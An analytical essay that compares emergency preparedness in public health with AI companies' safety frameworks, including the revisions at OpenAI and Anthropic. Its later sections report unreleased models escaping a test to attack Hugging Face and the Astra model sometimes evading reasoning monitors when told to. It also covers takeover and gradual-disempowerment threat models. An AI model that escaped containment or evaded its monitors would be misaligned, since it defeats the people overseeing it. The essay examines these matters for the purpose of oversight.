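An emergency plan usually starts from the point where something has already gone wrong, and it can overlook earlier decisions. The anthropologist Carlo Caduff, who studied American influenza experts, gives an example in a 2020 interview, Allegra Lab's *On Pandemic Prophecy, Unsustainable Lockdowns and the Magic of Numbers*. Governments closed hospitals to make health care more efficient, then asked the remaining ones to prepare for a pandemic. Planners assumed that the health system would not cope, so they looked for ways to limit the disaster instead of preventing it. In one month of the Covid-19 pandemic, American hospitals and nursing homes laid off more than 260,000 staff, partly because frightened patients stayed away and income fell.

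Lakoff similarly distinguishes maintaining infrastructure from preparing for its failure. A city can have a detailed flood plan and weak levees, as New Orleans did when Hurricane Katrina struck.

The objection is stronger for AI than for pandemics, because the companies that write the emergency plans are also building the hazard. When OpenAI explained its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it listed several changes in its "environment". One was that AI systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, so the company would need better safeguards. OpenAI was describing its own future products much as if they were events outside its control. In the same list, it wrote that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

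People who want to halt AI development reject this starting point. Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. He responded to OpenAI's new framework by accusing AI companies of racing to build uncontrollable systems while admitting the risks (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did.

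Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a fuller case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers don't know how to train AI systems to have the goals they intend. A system far more capable than people could therefore end up with goals of its own and outwit anyone who tried to stop it. They think nobody would get a second attempt, so they want an international ban before anyone builds such a system.

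Some invented figures show how this differs from planning a response. Suppose each new generation of models has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A better emergency plan would not change this figure, but stopping after two generations would reduce it to about 4 per cent. Many opponents of a halt think the real risk is much lower. They also point out that a halt would delay the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and that a country that stopped alone might fall behind one that carried on. Supporters answer the last point by calling for a treaty, although Chatham House considers binding agreements between the United States and China nearly impossible for now.

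However, halting AI development and preparing for an AI emergency require many of the same tools. To enforce a halt, a government would have to detect large training runs, send inspectors into data centres and have the legal power to switch off the computers. It would need much the same capabilities to contain an escaped model. A response plan would still be useful after a halt, because existing models would remain and somebody might break the agreement.

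Safety frameworks contain some precaution too, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level. But OpenAI would decide which safeguards were adequate, and the promise sets the conditions for continuing development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concludes that the company plans to keep releasing models above its thresholds and rely on safeguards. Preparedness therefore allows for a halt, but a company can fully follow its framework without ever asking whether it should stop permanently.

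### The smallpox campaign of 2003

The American smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003 shows how preparing for an attack can compete with everyday health work. Before the invasion of Iraq, White House officials worried that Iraq would retaliate by releasing smallpox in the United States. Collier and Lakoff, drawing on research by Dale Rose, report that the campaign was meant to "take smallpox off the table" as a threat to national security. It vaccinated less than 0.4 per cent of the 10 million people it targeted.

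The health workers who refused had good reasons. Nobody had caught smallpox anywhere since 1978. The vaccine had historically killed one or two of every million people vaccinated for the first time, or about 10 to 20 in 10 million. It also usually prevents or weakens the disease when given within about three days of exposure, so a hospital could store the vaccine and wait, as critics of the 1976 swine flu programme had recommended.

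Hillel Cohen, Robert Gould and Victor Sidel argued in *The Pitfalls of Bioterrorism Preparedness* (2004) that bioterrorism preparedness campaigns had diverted public health staff and money from urgent existing needs. A nurse screening volunteers for smallpox vaccination can't visit tuberculosis patients at the same time. It is harder to establish how many people became ill because of this diversion.

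Supporters of biodefence replied that the spending had a "dual use", because a stronger public health system would also help with natural outbreaks. This was sometimes true. During the global mpox outbreak of 2022, the United States used a newer vaccine that it had funded to protect against smallpox, a related disease. But Collier and Lakoff note that health officials and security experts often disagreed about which problems deserved attention. A laboratory that can identify many diseases is useful every year, but vaccinating nurses against smallpox does little for tuberculosis patients.

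Only some preparations for an AI emergency also help with other harms. A hospital that secures its computers against an escaped model also protects them from ordinary criminals, but testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon does little for someone who has lost a job.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model would be rated Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and did not include it in the list of risks needing more research.

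OpenAI said that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supported bills in Florida and California on identifying AI-generated content.

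OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion had failed. A manipulated election may not cause the deaths or financial losses that the company counts as severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz thinks this last requirement is the only technical explanation for removing persuasion, but objects that persuasion could be impossible to reverse because the people who would have to reverse it might have been persuaded not to.

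Experts who spoke to Goldman and Kahn disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI found it reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than helping somebody attack a computer network.

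A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people, described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

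The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

Speed seems to explain much of the difference. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

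In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants in the opinion experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

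The results weaken the argument that persuasion is too vague to measure, but they give some support to OpenAI's view that the harm can be undone. Mowshowitz was worried about much more persuasive systems, and the fact that today's effects fade is only weak reassurance about those. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effects in daily life will also depend on how often people talk to such systems.

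The evidence is better for OpenAI's claim that the remedy lies elsewhere. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes research with nearly 77,000 people, which found that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest. If OpenAI withheld a persuasive model, a political campaign could use one of these instead. Election rules and identity checks on social media would apply whichever model the campaign chose.

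Other companies and lawmakers have not accepted this as a reason to stop tracking the risk. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September, though the company later described it as exploratory. A study by Google DeepMind (2026) compared people's beliefs and behaviour after explicit steering by an AI model, after less explicit steering, and without AI.

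Harmful manipulation also reappears in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations in Europe and California. But OpenAI sets no graded levels for it, and still prefers to monitor for it after release rather than test for it beforehand. OpenAI's removal of persuasion in 2025 shows that a company's criteria for an emergency can exclude a slow harm, but not that work on the harm stopped.

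### Losing influence without an event

Persuasion involves a particular conversation that can be studied, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might have no identifiable beginning. In this scenario, people lose control of society without any sudden jump in AI capability or coordinated attack by AI systems.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. Companies need employees, who spend their wages on things they want, and governments need the taxes that employees pay. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on employing and consulting people will lose to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its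 citizens.

The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their position politically. Eventually people may be unable to command resources or affect important decisions, even if no AI system has ever disobeyed an instruction.

An alarm based on living standards might go off late. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of national income, which is close to the American share over the past century. The economy then grows by 5 per cent a year while the workers' share falls by two percentage points a year. Starting from a national income of 100, the figures would be:

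| Year | National income | Workers' share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 10 | 163 | 40% | 65 |
| 20 | 265 | 20% | 53 |

After ten years, workers would earn more than at the start, although they would have lost a third of their share. By the time their income fell below its starting level, they would have much less economic power to demand a change.

Emergency preparedness is designed to keep vital systems running, so it has difficulty with harm that arises while they are running. Electricity, transport and finance could work perfectly while serving people less and less. Adey and colleagues discuss Allen Feldman's idea that security officials see an "event" when something interrupts the normal movement of goods, money and people, but in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the harm comes from this normal movement.

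Safety frameworks do not help much either. The loss would be effectively irreversible, so it might meet OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. But OpenAI also requires a capability test that closely tracks the danger, and no test of a single model can show what will happen when thousands of companies adopt many models.

For slow harms, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs. Governments could do this through taxes, income support and labour law, without declaring an emergency. The British government's classification of AI as a chronic risk is consistent with this approach. These policies would probably slow the loss of income more than the loss of influence, since people who live on government payments still depend on the government's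 goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline include the feedback that worsens the decline but leave out the feedback that might stop it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a slow trend can reverse or turn into open conflict. Such a conflict could itself be a sudden emergency, and governments can prepare for unrest.

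Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They point out that past governments and economies, however cruel, relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people would resist while their work still mattered, and history can't settle this because people's work has always mattered.

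### Who decides what counts as an emergency

Anderson asks whose authority and expertise make some possible futures seem real enough to act on. After the Dark Winter exercise, for example, the participants' surprise and horror were used as evidence at congressional hearings. Their experience was real, but an exercise can make its organisers' assumptions feel like knowledge.

Declaring an emergency can also help people pursue other goals. Caduff gives the example of India, where the government began suspending important labour laws during the Covid-19 pandemic. Adey and colleagues warn that officials can use the idea of emergency to justify disproportionate policies. But they add that people across the political spectrum claim that there is an emergency, including climate activists and opponents of public spending cuts.

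AI developers still largely decide what counts as an emergency. OpenAI chose the five criteria for its framework, and its own advisory group decides whether an ambiguous model is covered. The week it revised the framework in 2025, the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing them.

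Some AI researchers make a similar complaint about people who want to halt development. In a 2023 joint statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the Future of Life Institute's letter for concentrating on hypothetical dangers. They wanted governments to deal with existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power, and to make companies disclose more about their systems. Their statement applies the critique to AI more directly than Jedlička, who mainly criticises scenarios of gradual decline.

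Jedlička does make the useful point that predictions can affect the world. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks that expecting a dramatic change in AI could similarly disrupt society before the change arrives. By the same reasoning, a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence soon may hurry its own developers and make an accident more likely.

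Somebody still has to decide which dangers to plan for, and naming none would also be a choice. A reasonable answer to the objection is to give more people a say. European and Californian rules already require OpenAI to consider risks it might have left out of its own framework. Lawmakers could go further by consulting teachers, trade unions and local health departments, who may notice slow harms before an AI company does.

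### What evidence of displacement would look like

The claim that preparing for catastrophe displaces work on slow harms is hard to test. Even if spending on catastrophe rose while spending on slow harms fell, the second might have fallen anyway, so researchers need a comparison to show that one caused the other.

Imagine two groups of similar American counties in 2003, of which only the first ran smallpox clinics. Tuberculosis nurses in the first group made 1,000 home visits in the year before the campaign and 800 during it. In the second group, the number fell from 1,000 to 950. The estimated effect of the campaign is the difference between the two changes:

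(800 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −150 visits

A loss of 150 visits would be evidence of displacement if nothing else had affected the two groups differently. Researchers would then have to find out whether more people had become ill.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people saw news headlines. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that warnings about catastrophe don't draw public concern away from immediate harms, but it reveals little about how companies and governments use their staff, which is harder to study.

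Legislators can also work on both kinds of harm. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and a separate law requiring safeguards for companion chatbots. This one example doesn't show what else the legislature might have done with the time.

The most useful evidence about OpenAI would be a record of who worked on persuasion before and after April 2025. If the same number of people moved to monitoring political misuse, the company only reorganised the work. The critics would have a clear case of displacement if those people instead moved to testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks and nobody replaced them.

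## Whether crossing a threshold leads to action

Supporters of thresholds expect that crossing one will make a company or government act. Sceptics expect the people in charge to reinterpret or rewrite the threshold once action becomes expensive. Three cases offer some evidence: the World Health Organization's declaration of an influenza pandemic in 2009, Anthropic's rewriting of its safety framework in February 2026, and OpenAI's decisions about a model called Astra in August 2026. The questions for each case are whether the threshold was clear, who judged whether it had been crossed, what it triggered, and whether anyone changed it as it came near.

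### The pandemic declaration of 2009

In April 2009 laboratories identified a new strain of H1N1 influenza in patients from Mexico and California. WHO had just revised its scale of six pandemic phases. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was causing sustained community outbreaks in at least one country. Phase 5 meant such outbreaks in at least two countries in the same WHO region, and phase 6, a pandemic, meant outbreaks in another region as well. None of these definitions depended on how many people the virus killed.

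Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, announced phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 two days later. By mid-May the virus was spreading in the Japanese cities of Kobe and Osaka, which arguably met the test for phase 6. But at WHO's annual assembly that month, several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, urged it to consider severity before declaring phase 6. Chan kept the criteria, waited for stronger evidence of spread and declared phase 6 on 11 June. By then 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases and 144 deaths, and Chan described the pandemic as moderate.

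WHO had added to the confusion with a web page that, until early May, described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". It removed the phrase after a journalist asked about it. The formal phases had never included the phrase, but the timing made it look as if WHO had lowered its threshold for declaring a pandemic. Chan also relied on an emergency committee whose members' names WHO kept almost entirely secret until August 2010, so outsiders could not check them for links to vaccine manufacturers.

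WHO's declaration of phase 6 had immediate consequences because governments had already tied vaccine purchases to it. In 2007 Britain had signed contracts with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter for enough vaccine to give everyone two doses, and these took effect with the declaration. Other European governments had similar "sleeping contracts".

The outbreak turned out to be much milder than the planners had feared. An early analysis of the Mexican outbreak put deaths at about 0.4 per cent of cases, whereas England's chief medical officer later estimated 26 deaths per 100,000 cases. In a country with 10 million cases, these rates would mean:

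10,000,000 × 0.004 = 40,000 deaths

10,000,000 × 0.00026 = 2,600 deaths

Manufacturers needed about five months to deliver the first doses, so a government that waited for the better estimate would have received its vaccine after the autumn wave. Spread was therefore a reasonable trigger for starting production, but a poor guide to how many doses to buy. Britain, France and Germany ended up with far more vaccine than people wanted and cancelled or renegotiated part of their orders. Contracts that started production at phase 6 but set the size of the order later would have avoided much of this surplus. Neustadt and Fineberg had criticised the 1976 programme for similarly failing to separate two decisions.

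Fineberg later chaired the independent review of WHO's response, which reported in 2011. The reviewers found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration, but they criticised the needlessly complex phases, the lack of a consistent measure of severity and the secrecy about the committee. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones and advised governments to act on their own assessments of risk. This made another automatic rush of purchases less likely but left governments without a shared trigger for action. After WHO's Covid-19 declaration in January 2020, many governments waited until March to take strong measures.

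### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's thresholds had already led to action once. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) records that in May 2025 the company provisionally declared, as a precaution and without proof, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It then applied its ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 later that year. Both companies could provide the safeguards and still sell their models.

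Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops the company's earlier promise to pause whenever risks exceed what the safeguards can handle. It now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but only recommends the much stronger security that might stop a government from stealing a model's weights.

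One of Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy was that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a future threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Holden Karnofsky, who had made the public case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on the new version. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, that Karnofsky maintains nobody can currently achieve the highest security level defined by RAND. The old policy also gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could force a very costly pause.

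Anthropic's main reason was competition. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Some invented figures show what this argument needs. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent

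If one of the five companies pauses and nothing else changes, the combined risk falls to 7.8 per cent. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other four to more than about 2.5 per cent. This could happen if the others took over the pausing company's customers and staff, or lost the benefit of its research. But the claim that it would happen needs its own evidence, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

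In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals it will grade itself on. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the reasoning is adequate. If the reasoning depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

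Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and Anthropic has not. It will rarely know this much about its competitors.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause, a footnote in its second version that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They would rather a company openly abandon a promise than keep one it would later evade. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

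Their article also sets out much of the case against the change. A public promise to pause discouraged Anthropic from releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because journalists and regulators would have noticed. An actual pause would have been a believable warning, because it would have hurt the company. A report in which the company admits to a high risk and then justifies releasing the model will not have the same effect. Some people complained that Anthropic had let its promise look more binding than it was, and they now trust its other promises less. Other developers may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

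The new policy probably describes Anthropic's intentions more accurately, but the change supports the sceptics' prediction about thresholds, because the company withdrew a demanding commitment before having to meet it. It also dropped a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

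### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic reworded that threshold in April and again in July. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic explains doubling with an example. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring:

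9 × 9 = 81-fold

In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall speed the same. Anthropic argued that such a case would give less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The decision is defensible, but it means that people could come to depend heavily on AI for research without the threshold being crossed. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

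The threshold for new biological weapons is a clearer test of whether a company changes its wording when a model gets close. In April, the threshold in version 3.2 covered any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7 from the same month, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic accepted that, on a literal reading, "many models already" give such help. It nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the danger it was worried about. On 26 May it changed the wording so that, to cross the threshold, a model must be able to replace the kind of world-leading specialist of whom there may be only a few hundred.

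The old wording may well have been bad, since a search engine can also help significantly. But Anthropic, which would have had to act on that wording, decided how to read it and then rewrote it. An outsider can't tell from this whether the company corrected a mistake or avoided having to act.

Not every revision loosened the policy. The April changes confirmed that Anthropic might pause for reasons not listed in the policy, and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a risk report. But the July version guarantees the full report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance would have seen it.

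### OpenAI and Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release.

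Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. "Many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement, but the definition is concrete enough to test.

OpenAI described its evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it take over a computer through a well-protected browser and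 gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and in the same announcement judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI decided the rating itself. In August it had said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model's abilities, but its September announcement includes no results from those groups. The results OpenAI published also reflect the special access it gives for defensive security work, not the standard product, so they are evidence of what Astra can do but not of how safe the released model is.

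Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions, with advice from the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear what part the Preparedness team played. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What the threshold set off

In July, unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident happened so close to the warning about Astra that it is easy to mistake actions caused by the incident for responses to the threshold.

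OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release. In its September account, the company said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and that it had used the time to secure its training systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The table groups the measures by the reasons OpenAI gave.

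| What OpenAI did | What set it off |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which a model could run code or use internet-connected tools | The Hugging Face incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | The threshold |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools, as well as its training and tests | The threshold |
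| Delayed Astra's release and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities | The threshold |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August | New security and alignment requirements, to which both contributed |

The threshold therefore led to action, including monitoring that OpenAI estimated added about 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. If its system flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes further rules from November. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

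It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Its framework required it to stop further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules. By 18 August it had defined stronger requirements and begun to apply them. This may satisfy the promise, which required OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, not to finish them. But none of its announcements that month gives the date it adopted a Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's development continued for a time when it should have stopped.

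OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but this did not happen. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was only then rewriting it. The delay helps anyone judging the case, because OpenAI had to apply a definition it had written 16 months earlier.

### The rule OpenAI would have applied in 2023

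OpenAI had already changed its rules substantially, though well before Astra.

| | December 2023 framework | Framework applied to Astra in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber capability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
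| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is High or lower | Halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; they must sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is Medium or lower | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

The new definition is easier to meet than the old one, because no model is likely to break into all the software in the world. Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the earlier Critical thresholds seemed too high.

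The release rule, by contrast, became looser. OpenAI (2025) restated the Medium limit in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, but dropped it two months later. Under the old rule, somebody would have had to rate the protected version of Astra as Medium before its release. A model rated Medium might make a skilled attacker twice as fast at important tasks, but could not develop valuable attacks on well-protected systems by itself.

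Nobody can say for certain whether Astra would have passed. The 2023 framework allowed OpenAI to count restricting a model to trusted users as a safeguard, and OpenAI did limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The model also refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt by a determined user had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past these refusals, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be:

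1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Attempts are not really independent, and Astra has other protections, including filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. But the figure shows why the refusals alone could not have justified a Medium rating.

The old rule at least required an answer on a fixed scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the 2025 version left it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. This matters for Astra because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports a weakness in one of the protections. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules, and decided that the protections were sufficient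 overall. Others could reasonably weigh the same evidence differently, and the 2025 framework sets no level they could use to check OpenAI's decision.

### The same ability at different companies

A company can also fail to act because it has not set a threshold. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no model from before 2026 had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

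OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a programme to give trusted users access. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of the policy described the danger but put off deciding what to do about it, and version 3.0 omitted it. Any limits Anthropic placed on Mythos Preview therefore depended on its judgement at the time, not on a commitment made in advance.

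Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model with limited access could therefore be rated High at OpenAI but fall below Google's threshold. Under its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company cannot reduce the risk. A model may not count as unique if a competitor has already released one that could do the same damage.

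The companies' thresholds for known biological weapons are more alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe a model that would substantially help people with limited expertise or resources. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have treated leading models as having reached this level, while Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not. The models may have differed, but outsiders cannot be sure because each company used its own tests.

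Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cyberattacks. Every company would strengthen its safeguards once a model had completed the whole 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. The budget matters because models do better when they can work for longer. The researchers add a statistical condition, but with the method they chose, a single success always satisfies it. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would trigger the rule in ten attempts with a probability of only:

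1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 50 attempts, the probability would be about 0.92. The researchers would set the number of attempts beforehand, so a company at least couldn't stop while the results look good.

They also estimate how far a company would have to restrict access. On their central assumptions, making a model like Mythos Preview available to everyone would add about $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cyberattacks. To keep the increase below $1 billion, restrictions would have to reduce exposure to roughly 1.5 per cent of what it would be if everyone had access. They chose many of the inputs themselves and left out the benefits to defenders, so the figure is more useful as a target for auditors than as a forecast. No regulator could enforce the common minimum yet, and California's law holds each developer only to its own framework.

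### What record would settle the question

| | WHO, 2009 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the threshold clear? | Yes, though officials could dispute the evidence of spread | No, by the company's own account | Fairly clear for the danger, much less so for the safeguards |
| Who judged it? | The director-general, advised by a largely anonymous committee | The company | The company |
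| What did it set off? | Vaccine contracts | Safeguards in 2025; since February 2026 mainly reports and goals | Paused work, monitoring and a delayed release |
| Did anyone change it as it came near? | Not the formal criteria, which WHO replaced in 2013 | Yes, several times | Not before the decision |

WHO's threshold had the most automatic effect because the vaccine manufacturers had signed contracts they could enforce, and Chan did not have to pay for the vaccine. An AI developer both judges whether it has reached a threshold and bears the cost of responding, and nobody outside the company has a contract that takes effect at that point. A government that buys AI services could write such a contract, for example one that suspends its purchases when a named outside tester reports a dangerous result. This would risk an expensive overreaction, as in 2009, so the contract should start with a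 measure that is easy to reverse.

Three cases can't show how often thresholds constrain companies. A better test would be a record of every decision about a model at or near a threshold, containing:

1. the exact wording in force when training began, and the release date planned at that time;
2. each relevant test result, with its date, the computing budget and the tools the model had;
3. what the company's safety advisers recommended, what its executives decided and why they differed;
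4. what work stopped, for how long and at what cost, leaving out anything the company had already planned;
5. every later change to the threshold, and whether the new wording would have reversed an earlier decision.

Much of this information probably exists. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Companies could show the sensitive parts to an independent auditor instead of publishing them.

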